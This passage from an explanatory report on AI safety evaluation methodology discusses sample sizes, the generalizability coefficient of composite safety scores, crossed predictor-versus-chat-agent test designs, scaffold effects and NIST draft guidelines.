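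A narrow margin takes many items. For two systems that each pass 80% of n independent items, the interval extends on either side of the measured difference by

1.645 × √(2 × 0.80 × 0.20 / n).

This equals 2 points when n is about 2,200. Even then, the systems would pass only if their measured scores were identical. With a margin of 5 points, n falls to about 350 items. Testing both systems on the same items usually helps by removing some of the noise.

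Encarnación and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 197 questions per benchmark to detect a "small" difference. By the convention they used, a fall from 80% to about 71% is small. A company that cares about a 2-point difference in leaks needs a much larger test, or has to accept an inconclusive result.

### The generalizability coefficient

After all this work, it is tempting to average everything into one safety score. The *generalizability coefficient*, or G, measures how far such an average would hold up if the evaluator had chosen other benchmarks of the same kind. In its simplest form, it is

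G = Vₛ / (Vₛ + Vₘ / n).

Vₛ is the variance between the systems' averages over all the benchmarks the evaluator might have chosen. Vₘ is the variance from random error and from each system doing unusually well on some benchmarks and unusually badly on others. The number of benchmarks in the average is n. If G is 1, the differences between the systems' averages would be the same with any other selection of benchmarks. If G is 0, those differences come only from the selection and chance.

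For the composite of four safety benchmarks, Gringras obtained a G of 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. G is the share of the variation in composite scores that reflects general differences between the models. The interval is so wide that the composite could be useless or very reliable, and six models and four benchmarks are too few to tell which.

The simple formula shows how wide that range is. If G is 0.251 with four benchmarks, an evaluator would need about 48 similar benchmarks to raise it to 0.80. If G is 0.879, three would be enough, and if G is 0, no number would be enough. Gringras therefore claims only that this composite can't support a decision about whether to release a model, not that a composite is worthless.

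The same study found that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. Scaffolds can still matter for individual models. When one scaffold makes Opus 4.6 more sycophantic and Llama 4 less so, the changes largely cancel in that scaffold's average effect.

Missing results can also distort a composite. In direct calls, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest pooled score, 89.6%, and Opus 4.6 came second with 85.2%. But Gemini had no valid results on sycophancy, the benchmark on which the other five models averaged only 33.8%. Without the sycophancy items, Opus's score rises to about 94%, above Gemini's. A profile with "not applicable" in Gemini's sycophancy column shows the missing result, which a single column of averages would hide.

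### One base model trained both ways

The crossed design still compares two finished systems, which may differ in size, age and training data. If the predictor was trained on more text about data protection, that alone might explain its 9-point advantage. In a stronger test, the evaluator starts with one base model and trains one copy as a predictor and another as a chat agent, so both have the same size and initial knowledge. The evaluator then tests each copy through both interfaces, and any system effect must come from the later training.

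Reblitz-Richardson's comparison of Meta's and Ai2's chat models, which shared a base model, used part of this idea. But Meta and Ai2 used different data and methods in later training, so the result could not show whether the data or the methods mattered. A planned experiment would train both copies on the same documents with the same amount of computing.

LawZero's method changes both the training text and the training target. If the predictor copy did better, either change could be the reason. To separate their effects, researchers would need to train some copies on sorted text and others on ordinary text, then give half of each group predictor training and the other half chat training.

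The main cost is the number of training runs. Two copies trained in exactly the same way can get different scores by chance, so one copy of each kind is not enough. Suppose that scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With three runs per method, the standard error of the difference between two methods is

3 × √(1/3 + 1/3) ≈ 2.4 points.

A 9-point difference would then be fairly clear, but a 3-point difference would not. The two-method version needs six training runs, and the four-way version twelve. Somebody would also have to finish the procedure for sorting the text. Researchers would probably begin with a small open model to keep the cost down. The result might not hold for a large model.

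The test would not fully settle LawZero's central argument, because both copies would inherit any unintended goals that the base model had acquired by imitating human writing. If the copies turned out equally safe, LawZero could still argue that a Predictor trained from scratch would be safer. A clear advantage for the predictor copy would be more informative, because it would show that the later training helps even when it starts from a base model that LawZero distrusts.

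### The official guidelines

The US government has published voluntary draft guidelines for tests of this kind. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft on 30 January 2026. The draft came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of NIST that tests advanced AI, and has sections on defining objectives, running tests and reporting results.

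The comment period ended on 31 March, but a final version does not appear to have been published yet. The center's news list at NIST, which may be incomplete, did not include one in early December, though it did include a newer draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. The center is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

A later document explains what the draft's principle of comparability means in practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft and speaks for a group of ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union. It divides comparability into two parts:

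- **Scoring** should always be the same for every system, with the same criteria, instructions and graders.
- **Producing the answers** can vary with the purpose. An evaluator who wants to know whether a particular prompt suits one model better should hold the prompt and settings constant. An evaluator who wants to know what each model can do should find conditions that suit it, and record every change made along the way.

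The second part lets the evaluator choose among identical prompts, best performance and normal use. The first part is harder to meet when a formula scores the predictor's numbers and a judge model grades the chat agent's actions, as in the native comparison of 90 with 70. The crossed design solves this because both systems give the same kind of output within each column, so one grader can score them all.

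The guidance covers only part of the comparison. The international document mainly concerns capability tests. It leaves out refusal tests, agent tests and tests of how likely a system is to behave in a certain way, though it says that many of its practices also apply to agents. The document fits the probability column reasonably well, because recognizing a harmful upload is close to a capability, but the action column needs other guidance. In August, NIST (2026) introduced a broader framework, TEVV-Athlon, meant to suit statistical models as well as language models and agents.

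NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* describes how to analyse results with *mixed models*, which treat the test items as a sample from a larger set of possible items. NIST tested the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks, and reports that it can estimate how hard each item is and how much of the variation comes from different sources. An evaluator could use the same method to estimate the system effect, the interface effect and their interaction at the same time.

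### Uses the systems were not built for

LawZero could reasonably object to the predictor's score of 80. The Predictor's job is to estimate probabilities, and its score for acting depends on a scaffold that the evaluator may have written just for the test. The chat agent's developer could similarly object to the score of 82, since most customers don't use a chat agent to produce bare probabilities. The international guidelines partly support these objections by advising evaluators to reproduce the conditions of real use as far as is practical.

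But the native comparison doesn't match a real choice either, because a company that wants a gate for its uploads will choose between two systems that judge, and one that wants an assistant to handle complaints will choose between two systems that act. The predictor's 8-point lead is relevant to the first choice and its 10-point lead to the second, but the 20-point gap is relevant to neither.

The crossed uses are also fairly realistic, because LawZero plans a scaffold that lets the Predictor act, and chat models already serve as gates and forecasters.

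The quality of the scaffold is a more serious problem. Suppose that a second scaffold, which includes more of the company's records in the context, raises the predictor's score for acting from 80 to 86. The other three scores stay the same, so the system effect becomes

½ × [(90 − 82) + (86 − 70)] = 12,

and the interface effect falls to 8. Three points that seemed to come from the interface came from a poor scaffold. The evaluator can reduce this risk by inviting each developer to supply or approve the scaffold for its own system before seeing the test items. Testing two scaffolds and reporting both results, here 9 and 12 points, would show how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

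If nobody can build a workable scaffold, the evaluator should mark the predictor's acting score "not applicable" and compare the systems only on probabilities. The evaluator could not then divide the 20 points between system and interface, but the 8-point lead would still come from a test both systems took in the same form.
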